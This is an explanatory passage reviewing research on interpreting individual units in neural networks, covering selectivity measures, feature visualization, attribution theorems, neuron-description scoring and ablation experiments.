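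| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both judges found a pattern | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Most neurons therefore had a pattern, but it usually changed with the collection. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to BERT giving similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so that sentences on one topic form a cluster. Suppose one collection has clusters about songs, jobs and physics, and the song cluster lies furthest along a neuron's axis. The top ten sentences will then all be about songs. In a collection without songs, another cluster will lie furthest out, and the neuron will seem to detect that topic instead. A linear classifier could usually identify which of the four collections a sentence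 came from, which shows that the collections did occupy different regions.

Some neurons did have a consistent relation to the text. The researchers sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups, from lowest to highest activation of a neuron, and counted how often common words appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It did so in all four collections for 1.9 percent of pairs, compared with about one in 13 million expected by chance. Most of these words were ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which people would not identify as the theme of ten sentences.

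The "neurons" in this study were the numbers in a layer's output, which have no nonlinearity. On the standard view, such a layer has no privileged basis, so we would expect random directions to have as many patterns as neurons did. The result is weaker evidence about neurons that do have a nonlinearity, but the advice to test a description on several datasets applies to any unit. Top examples can be a poor guide even within a single dataset. In image networks, people had trouble using them to predict weaker activations.

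### Hits and false alarms

Top examples can also be right about what a unit responds to while exaggerating how well the unit detects it. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of beagles and 999,000 other photographs. A unit is active on 600 of the beagles and 3,000 of the others. Then:

hit rate = 600 / 1,000 = 60%

false-alarm rate = 3,000 / 999,000 = 0.3%

precision = 600 / (600 + 3,000) = 17%

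Precision is the share of beagles among the images that activate the unit. It is low despite the tiny false-alarm rate because there are 999 other photographs for every beagle. The 50 images that activate the unit most may still all be beagles, if it responds most strongly to the clearest ones. Precision depends on the mix of images. With 1,000 beagles and only 1,000 other photographs, the same unit would be active on about three of the others, and its precision would be above 99 percent.

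Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on about 5,200 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had earlier called a unit an object detector if more than 75 percent of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. One AlexNet unit passes easily, because 59 of its top 60 images are monarch butterflies. But those 59 are less than 5 percent of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

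A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in more of everything else. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that gives the best value of:

informedness = hit rate − false-alarm rate

This unit's best informedness was 0.82, so its hit rate was at least 82 percent and its false-alarm rate at most 18 percent. Yet about 99 percent of the images above the threshold were not monarchs, because fewer than 2 in every 1,000 images were. (The paper calls this 99 percent a false-alarm rate, but it is the share of images above the threshold that were false alarms.) The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, also responded to monarchs, and more than 99 percent of the images above its threshold were something else. The lowest such share for any unit was 96 percent. The researchers also measured the share of a class's images that activated a unit more strongly than every image of any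 other class. The highest share for any unit was 8 percent, and they concluded that the hidden layers contain no object detectors.

That conclusion depends on how much we expect of a detector, which Gale and colleagues acknowledge is a question of terminology. A unit that responds to more than four fifths of monarchs and fewer than a fifth of other images is informative, and later layers can combine it with other units. The experiment counts against the caption "monarch detector", but the unit may still detect something else very well, such as a pattern on monarchs' wings.

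Comparing average activations can be just as misleading. One common measure of class selectivity is:

(average for the class − average for other images) / (average for the class + average for other images)

If a unit is active on a single image of a beagle and on nothing else in the dataset, its selectivity for beagles is 1, the highest possible value. One AlexNet unit scored 0.94 for its preferred class, although only 11 of its top 100 images belonged to that class. Another scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

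The choice of measure can also change how many selective units a network seems to have. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) applied four measures of face selectivity to a network that they knew had specialized parts for faces. Up to 20 percent of the units in a layer counted as face-selective by a simple ratio, which requires a unit to respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other things. At most 3 percent did by the three statistical measures, which also account for variation between images. A unit with an average activation of 2 for faces and 1 for other images would pass the ratio test even if its activations varied so much that a single one revealed almost nothing about whether the image showed a face.

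When Lado and Dobs measured whole channels instead of single positions, one of the statistical measures became the most lenient, selecting up to 35 percent of the channels. None of the measures produced a ranking close to that from an experiment that disabled the channels. But when each measure selected 96 channels, a classifier could identify individual faces about equally well from each set. The measures may therefore agree better about groups of channels than about individual ones, although we would need the result for 96 random channels to know whether selecting them helped at all.

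### The best label out of a thousand

Automatic labelling makes it easier to find a match by luck. Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, compares each unit with more than a thousand concepts and keeps the best match. Suppose a unit has no connection to any concept, and each concept has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a certain score with it. If there are 1,000 concepts and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one of them reaches that score is:

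1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A score that would be impressive for a label chosen in advance is therefore ordinary for the best-scoring label in such a search. Labels such as "car", "wheel" and "road" tend to occur together, though, so a thousand labels give fewer than a thousand independent chances of a high score.

To estimate how high a unit's best score could be by chance, we can pair its activations with the labels of the wrong images and search all the concepts again for the best score. We can repeat this with many different pairings. The unit's real best score should be higher than nearly all of the scores from these searches. To avoid overestimating how well the winning label fits, we can choose the label using half of the images and calculate its score on the other half.

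Luck alone cannot explain most of the matches that Network Dissection reports, because a unit that marked pixels at random would usually score far below the 0.04 cut-off. Luck matters more for concepts that cover very few pixels. It also cannot explain the monarch unit. If we drew 60 images at random from 1,000 equally common classes, the most common class would usually have two images, not 59.

A bigger problem is that the best label on the list may still be a poor one. Gale and colleagues tested 25 units in one layer of InceptionV1 that earlier researchers, using Network Dissection, had identified as bus detectors. They used 100,000 photographs, including 300 of buses. The best unit's top 100 images included 58 buses, compared with an average of 0.3 in a random 100. But the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" had none in its top 100. Nearly every bus photograph activated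 it to some extent, but so did 82 percent of the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Network Dissection also measures where in an image a unit activates, and because a photograph with a different label can still show a bus. Still, a score above 0.04 does not guarantee that a unit responds most strongly to the thing in its label.

The right baseline depends on the claim. In the BERT study, 80 percent of neurons had a pattern, compared with only 14 percent of random sets of sentences, so the top sentences had more in common than chance would produce. But 82 percent of random directions also had a pattern, so there was no evidence that the neurons were special. To show that training produced the patterns, the researchers would have needed to compare the network with one that had random weights. The two judges often disagreed about the random sets, and with a single judge about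 a third of those sets would have counted as having a pattern.

### Visualizations made to order

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that the feature visualizations of their units showed whatever the researchers wanted, while the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before. This works because feature visualization starts from random noise and ends with an artificial-looking image, so a small classifier can easily distinguish the image at every stage from a photograph.

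Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers, D is a unit that responds to donuts, and E is the classifier's output, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. In simplified form, the researchers add three units:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but synthesizing an image to maximize its activation produces a donut. With a specially designed unit in place of D, the result can be any picture, and the researchers chose the Mona Lisa. When they altered the whole last layer of InceptionV1 like this, its accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1 to 68.7 percent, because the classifier occasionally labeled a photograph as synthetic.

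A second method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that synthesized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added a component to each unit that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the highest level seen with photographs. This made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical, without changing the network's accuracy.

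Someone could use such tricks to hide a network's behaviour from an auditor, but the researchers concede that this may rarely be a realistic threat. The experiments matter more as proof that a unit's response to synthetic images need not reveal its response to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the two differ in an ordinary network, using an unaltered InceptionV1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, so they could compare the unit's visualization with photographs of that class. For every earlier layer, they measured how similar the activations were, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The similarity was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for a "cat" visualization resembled those for photographs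 of cats about as little as the activations for photographs of pizza did. The similarity increased only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That seems too strong. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people could usually tell from visualizations alone which of two extreme photographs activated a unit more, so the visualizations must contain some information about how the units respond to photographs. Researchers who use the method have long recommended combining it with real images. Geirhos and colleagues agree, and they advise using visualizations to come up with ideas about a unit, not to confirm them.

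More realistic visualizations do not necessarily solve the problem. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) scores visualization methods partly by how close their images come to real photographs in a network's intermediate layers. It notes that methods that have learned what photographs look like will inevitably score well, because they can produce only natural-looking images. Some of the realism therefore comes from the image generator rather than the unit. Gale and colleagues used such a generator to make 100 images for each of thousands of AlexNet units, but the realism did not make hidden units easy to interpret. For 59 percent of output-layer units, at least 80 percent of participants saw a common object in the images. This was true of fewer than 5 percent of units in the two hidden layers tested. Participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour or texture, so the other units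 may still have had a pattern.

#### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Suppose someone knows exactly which images activate a unit most and least, and the activation for each, and has to predict the activation for another image. Guessing halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. If the unit could be any function that a neural network can compute, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

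Even a linear unit with two pixels shows why. Let both pixels range from 0 to 1, and compare two units:

a = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

a = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Two units can both reach their maximum activation of 1 at the image (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical. But on the image (1, 0), one unit's activation is 0.9 and the other's is 0.1.

This example depends on maximizing the activation within a fixed range of brightness. With the penalty on large pixel values that Simonyan and colleagues used, the two visualizations would be proportional to the weights and easy to tell apart. The theorem proves that, for any unit, a very different unit with the same extremes is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one. If we know enough about the unit in advance, for example that its activation can change only slowly from one image to the next, the extremes can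 be informative.

### What an attribution can guarantee

Feature attribution methods give each pixel a number meant to show its importance for the output. Two of the best known are integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image, and SHAP, which averages the effect of including a pixel over many combinations of other pixels. People often take a positive value to mean that brightening the pixel would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than guessing.

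Three units with a single pixel, x, illustrate the problem. The present value is x = 1, and the baseline is 0.

| Activation | At x = 0 | At x = 1 | Integrated gradients | Gradient at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4x up to x = 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Making the pixel slightly brighter raises the activation of the unit in the top row, leaves the middle one unchanged and lowers the bottom one. Integrated gradients gives 1 in each case because its values must add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. With only one pixel, the value equals that difference.

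The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues extends this to any number of pixels, under four conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that its values add up to the output for the image minus the average output for the baseline. It is also linear: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel gets the value that its own function would get alone.
- The pixel can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that we are asking about. A black baseline usually does.
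- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way near the present value of the pixel and consist of simple linear pieces elsewhere. Networks with ReLUs satisfy this if they are large enough.
- The user sees only the attribution, and has to do well for every possible model, not just on average.

Suppose the user wants to tell whether a model's output rises or falls as the pixel gets brighter. Under these conditions, the hit rate the user can guarantee is never higher than the false-alarm rate the user has to accept, so the user can guarantee no better than a coin toss. The proof uses the same idea as the table. It takes two models that behave differently near the image and adjusts them elsewhere until their attributions are equal.

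The failure remains however small a change we ask about, because the attribution still depends on what the model does far from the image, between it and the baseline. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change.

As with the theorem about visualizations, the worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also trained networks on eight datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing almost everywhere. On tables of data, such as chemical measurements of wine, the gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better. On three sets of small images, every method, including the gradient, did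 about as well as guessing. Gradients can vary quickly between similar images, so a 10 percent change may be too large for the gradient to predict its effect in an image network.

A reliable alternative is to change the pixel and run the network again. If the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the pixel, and we try n random changes of up to δ, then the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is at least:

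1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises steeply if several pixels have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten pixels require roughly 20,000 runs for similar certainty. This is practical for testing a specific claim about a small part of one image, but not for mapping every combination of pixels.

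### Written explanations and their scores

A description of a neuron in words can also sound right and be wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues had obtained from GPT-4. They randomly sampled 300 from the 0.6 percent that GPT-4 had found most useful for predicting activations, all scoring at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

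One study tested 300 neuron descriptions by having a language model write phrases that fit each description and by searching a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron. Only 64 percent of the fitting phrases activated the neuron, and only 50 percent of the activating phrases fit the description. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores did no better, but all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

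The GPT-4 scores could be so high because they came from only ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only a 0.5 percent chance that the five random passages will reveal the mistake.

Huang and colleagues tested a broader claim than Bills and colleagues had made. Bills and colleagues claimed only that a high-scoring description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations, but Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Many descriptions are also too vague to test fairly. More than 30 percent contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes tomatoes.

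Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the model's answers. They copied the activations of chosen neurons from one sentence into another and checked whether the answer changed to match the first sentence. For example, if the chosen neurons carry the location, copying their activations from "The capital of Canada is" into the same sentence about another country should make the model answer "Ottawa". In most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Neurons chosen by measuring what they responded to changed it much more often, so the failure was at least partly due to the descriptions.

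#### Two checks for a scoring metric

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the metrics themselves in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They start with a unit that responds to pets. Suppose the test images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Explanation | Share of active images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
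|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we look only at the images that activate the unit, "animal" seems as good as "pet". If we look only at images that fit the explanation, "dog" and "cat" seem as good as "pet". Only the last column singles out the right answer. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first of these shares recall and the other precision, whereas Gale and colleagues use "precision" for the share of active images that fit.)

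Two tests generalize this example. The missing labels test randomly removes half the labels from a unit's correct explanation, to simulate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds wrong labels at random until there are twice as many, to simulate one that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90 percent of units in every version of the tests, which covered real units from image and language models as well as idealized ones.

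Of 18 metrics, five passed:

- the correlation between activations and labels
- cosine similarity, which is like correlation but does not subtract the averages
- the F1 score, which combines the two shares in the table
- intersection over union, the score that Network Dissection uses
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the two shares over all thresholds

Most of the other measures failed because units often respond to something rare. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 100,000 inputs, and an overly broad explanation fits those 10 and 10 others. The explanation is still correct for 99.99 percent of the inputs, so accuracy hardly changes, while intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5.

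Several popular evaluations failed the extra labels test. In one, people see only the inputs that activate a unit most and judge whether the explanation fits them. Another is AUC, the chance that an input that activates the unit fits the explanation better than an input that doesn't activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the two-choice experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues as a close relative of AUC, so people could do well in those experiments even if their idea of what activates the unit was too broad. Correlation also failed when half of the inputs were drawn from those that activate the unit most, as in a similar method used by Bills and colleagues. This explains how the descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested could score so high.

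The researchers then applied the metrics to units whose meaning they already knew, such as those in the output layer, to see whether correct explanations scored higher than incorrect ones. Correlation averaged 0.88 and intersection over union 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0. Correlation scored only 0.66 when half of the inputs came from those with the highest activations.

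Passing both checks is a minimum requirement for a metric. Cosine similarity passes but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Intersection over union also passes, but it was the score used to identify the doubtful bus detectors. Intersection over union can rank a better label above a worse one, but a cut-off of 0.04 allows labels that fit badly. No metric can find the right explanation if that explanation isn't among the candidates.

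## Does a unit's pattern show what the network uses it for?

To find out what a unit does for the network, researchers have to intervene. They can ablate the unit, force it to a high value, or train a network to work without such units. In these experiments, researchers have found that removing some units with clear patterns has little effect, and that other units have effects no one would expect from the inputs that activate them.

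### Removing a unit, and removing its copy

The result of an ablation can depend on whether the unit's activation is fixed at zero or at its average. Suppose a channel for floppy ears has an activation of 0 on 95 percent of photographs and 10 on the rest, so its average is 0.5. Setting it to zero changes nothing for the 95 percent, but setting it to 0.5 changes the next layer's input for every photograph, as if each contained a faint trace of an ear. Now suppose another unit's activation is always between 5 and 5.2. Setting it to zero takes a large amount away from the next layer's input, which never happened in training, so the damage may have little to do with what the unit distinguishes. Setting it to its average removes only the small differences between photographs.

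In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing channels at their averages did more damage than setting them to zero in convolutional networks for small photographs, so they used zero in their other experiments. Their networks had ReLUs, which often output zero anyway, so the case of the floppy ears may explain the difference.

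The main trap in either method is redundancy. Suppose two units, u₁ and u₂, are copies of each other. Both have an activation of 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and the network answers "dog" if:

u₁ + u₂ > 0.5

For a dog, the sum is 2. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 1, so the network still recognizes every dog, but removing both leaves 0, and it recognizes none. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network uses only these two units to recognize dogs. Removing each pair in turn would show that they matter, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and if there were a third copy, the network would still recognize dogs after any pair was removed.

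Gurnee and colleagues found that GPT-2 neurons that respond to one particular word often have many near-duplicates. Dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step, may encourage such copying. As Morcos and colleagues point out, a network could compensate for the missing units by storing the same information in several units. They trained small networks with dropout rates of 10 to 30 percent and then removed more and more units. The networks lost hardly any accuracy on their training images until the share removed reached the dropout rate. After that, networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct labels.

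### Are selective units more important?

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether selective units matter more than others. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For each unit or channel, they calculated a common index of class selectivity: the average activation for its preferred class minus the average for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. They then set the unit or channel to zero and measured how much the network's error on new images increased.

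In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. Pooling all the layers also makes selective channels look unimportant, partly because they tend to be in later layers, where removing a channel did less damage. The later layers, examined separately, showed no relationship between selectivity and damage.

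Morcos and Barrett (2018) write in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. Cat neurons could still be important, but a neuron's clear preference didn't help to predict how much damage its removal would do. The research paper also suggests that highly selective units may be harmful. Part of the evidence is that batch normalization, which usually improves networks, made their channels less selective. This evidence is weak because batch normalization changes much else besides selectivity.

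The index also measures only one kind of selectivity. Six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10 are animals. If a unit had an activation of 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle, its average for the preferred class would be 1, and its average for the other nine classes would be 5/9. Its selectivity would be:

(1 − 5/9) / (1 + 5/9) ≈ 0.29

A perfect animal detector would therefore count as fairly unselective. Morcos and colleagues knew about this limitation. They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes, and got similar results. But they did not measure selectivity for features such as fur or wheels, and they left open whether their conclusion extends to those.

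#### Small losses overall, large losses for some classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They studied a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy for youth hostels by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15.

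These numbers are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. A 0.2-point drop in the average equals a combined drop of 73 points across the classes (0.2 × 365), and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, which by itself lowers the overall average by less than 0.14 points.

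For over half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Looking for the worst result among 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some classes will do worse by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, removed one of the new directions, rotated the activations back, and again looked for the worst-affected class. Removing random directions did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing units did, so chance alone cannot explain the result. The comparison also shows that this network's units have a special role, in addition to matching human concepts better than random directions do.

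Selectivity predicted this kind of damage better than it predicted overall damage, but still not well. Barrett and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the change in accuracy for its worst-affected class (negative because accuracy falls). Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. They trained it on the units of three networks and tested it on two others, where it was right 38 percent of the time. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but someone using it to infer a unit's function would be wrong more often than right.

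The damage also depended on how the network was trained. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet reduced the damage that removing any one unit could do to a class, and dropout in the last convolutional layer reduced it greatly. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks, but the standard AlexNet has none, so the choice of networks may explain part of the disagreement.

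### Removing the units that a class needs most

If a network uses several units to recognize a class, removing the most important ones together should lower its accuracy on that class more than removing any one alone. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

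In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test on VGG-16, trained on the same 365 kinds of places. For each class, they used the training images to rank the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone hurt the network's performance on that class. They then used new images to measure how well the network separated the class from all the others, so channels that ranked high by chance could not inflate the result. The test was balanced, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

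| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four channels, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the balanced accuracy for ski resorts to 64.0 percent. Balanced accuracy understates the damage. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4 percent means that it recognizes about 63 percent of ski resorts, and a score of 53.5 percent means about 7 percent. The other classes gave similar results. On average, removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

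This is good evidence that the network needs a small set of channels for each class. It is less direct evidence about patterns, because Bau and colleagues chose the channels for their effects and looked at their patterns afterwards. Many important channels had a readable pattern, but a channel with a readable pattern might still be unimportant. They did find that channels ranked among the four most important for many classes generally matched labelled concepts better than channels that were important to one class or none. A snow detector, for example, could help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and mountain paths. Such a unit can be useful and still score low on a measure of selectivity for single classes.

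Bau and colleagues found further support in adversarial examples. When they altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, activations fell in the channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered photographs, the channels that changed most were the ones that ablation had identified as important for the original class and the false one.

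#### Switching units on and off in an image generator

Bau and colleagues also chose units by their patterns and then tested the units' effects, which is closer to the inference a reader of a map wants to make. They used a generative adversarial network, which turned random numbers into realistic images of churches. Its units act before the image exists, so they can't detect anything in it. A unit's "pattern" here is the kind of object that tends to appear where the unit is active.

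Researchers set to zero the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Across 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 percent. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. These units, chosen by their patterns, therefore do help to draw trees. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must contribute too. Removing 20 units together also doesn't show what any one of them does.

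Forcing the 20 best-matching door units to a high value could add a door to a building. The door's size and style suited the building, and the method worked especially well where there was already a window. The same units at the same values almost never produced a door on a tree or in the sky. Later layers evidently combine the door units with information about the surroundings, so the caption "draws doors" describes the units' effect only in some places.

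### Training a network to avoid selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argue that ablation can't show whether selective units are needed in the first place. Removing a unit damages a network that learned to work with that unit, and copies may hide the damage. They therefore changed the training instead. The ordinary training loss measures how much probability the network gives to wrong answers, and they added a term for selectivity:

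loss = ordinary loss − α × (average selectivity)

They measured selectivity with the same index as Morcos and colleagues. They averaged it over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units didn't count for more, and left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes. Training minimizes the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up.

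They trained 20 networks for each setting. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity at first improved accuracy:

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as for α = 0 |

Further cuts in selectivity reduced accuracy. Two other networks, trained on CIFAR-10, did not improve with less selectivity, but they lost little accuracy. A ResNet-20 kept its accuracy when selectivity was cut from its usual level by a factor of about 2.5, and lost about 2 points when it was cut by a factor of 20. A network similar to VGG-16 lost about 1 point when selectivity was cut by a factor of ten.

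Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at α = 5 the accuracy of the ResNet-18 fell to about 25 percent. Leavitt and Morcos saw similar effects when they applied the extra term only to the last three layers, so the harm can't come entirely from forcing early units, which detect edges useful for every class, to specialize in one. They also checked whether the units had become silent on most images, which is an easy way to get a high index, but most were still active on at least 80 percent of images.

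#### Was the selectivity only hidden?

A network could satisfy the extra term without giving up selectivity by mixing features across units in a way that simple combinations of the units can undo.

Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the low-selectivity networks had only mixed their units. First, they compared the networks' layers using a distance that ignores rotations and other linear mixing. With mixing alone, the low-selectivity networks should have been as close to ordinary networks as to each other, but they were further from the ordinary ones. Second, they searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell, so selectivity had decreased in the layer as a whole and not just in its individual units. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum stayed about the same. This makes sense because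 the output layer has to separate the classes using a weighted sum of what it receives.

#### What is possible and what is usual

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to perform well. The experiment supports this for networks that classify images, but a network trained to avoid selective units may work differently from an ordinary one. Suppose an ordinary network recognizes beds with one bed unit, and a specially trained network recognizes them just as well with a mixture of 50 units. This shows that a network can recognize beds without a bed unit, but the ordinary network might still need the one it has. Zhou and colleagues found that removing such a unit from an ordinary network can do harm.

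The gain of 2 points also does not necessarily mean that selective units had been doing harm, because many kinds of terms added to the loss improve accuracy by preventing a network from fitting its training images too closely.

Other kinds of selectivity may matter more. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study in which Ukita found that convolutional networks with more units selective for edge orientation tended to perform better on new images, and that removing such units did more damage than removing less selective ones.

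### Selective and active

A unit can be highly selective and still have too little activity to influence the next layer. Setting a unit's activation a to zero changes a weighted sum in the next layer by w × a, where w is the connecting weight. A unit with an activation of 0.01 for beagles and 0 for everything else is perfectly selective, but with ordinary weights, removing it changes almost nothing.

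Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested selectivity and magnitude together in AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101. For each class and layer, they measured a unit's selectivity as its average activation for the class minus its average for other classes, and its magnitude as its average activation for all images. They split the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then split each of these into four by magnitude, which gave 16 equal groups. They then set every unit in one group to zero and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes.

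In all four networks, removing the group with both the highest selectivity and the highest magnitude did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG-16, few other groups mattered, and the damage seemed to jump at this group instead of building up gradually. Removing it from one layer of AlexNet moved the class "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. Removing any group from any layer moved the class "junco", a small bird, down by no more than 60 places. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, other groups mattered as well.

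Hayne and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on each group's activations to test how well they predicted the class. Groups that responded strongly to the class did well, but so did groups that responded more to everything else, since low activity in those units also indicates the class. Removing these groups did not affect the network's ability to recognize the class. A researcher can therefore read information from units that the network doesn't need for the task.

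The results help explain why selectivity alone had predicted so little, since it doesn't distinguish strong units from weak ones. Part of the effect may come from the method, because setting very active units to zero disturbs the network more than zeroing quiet ones. Fixing the units at their averages instead would have been a useful check. But magnitude isn't the whole explanation, because zeroing groups that were just as active relative to their peers but less selective did much less damage in AlexNet and VGG-16.

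### A clear pattern that others share

The best-known selective neuron in a language model comes from an LSTM, a type of network that processes text in order and updates a list of numbers as it goes. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A simple cut-off on this unit's activation correctly classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit contained almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

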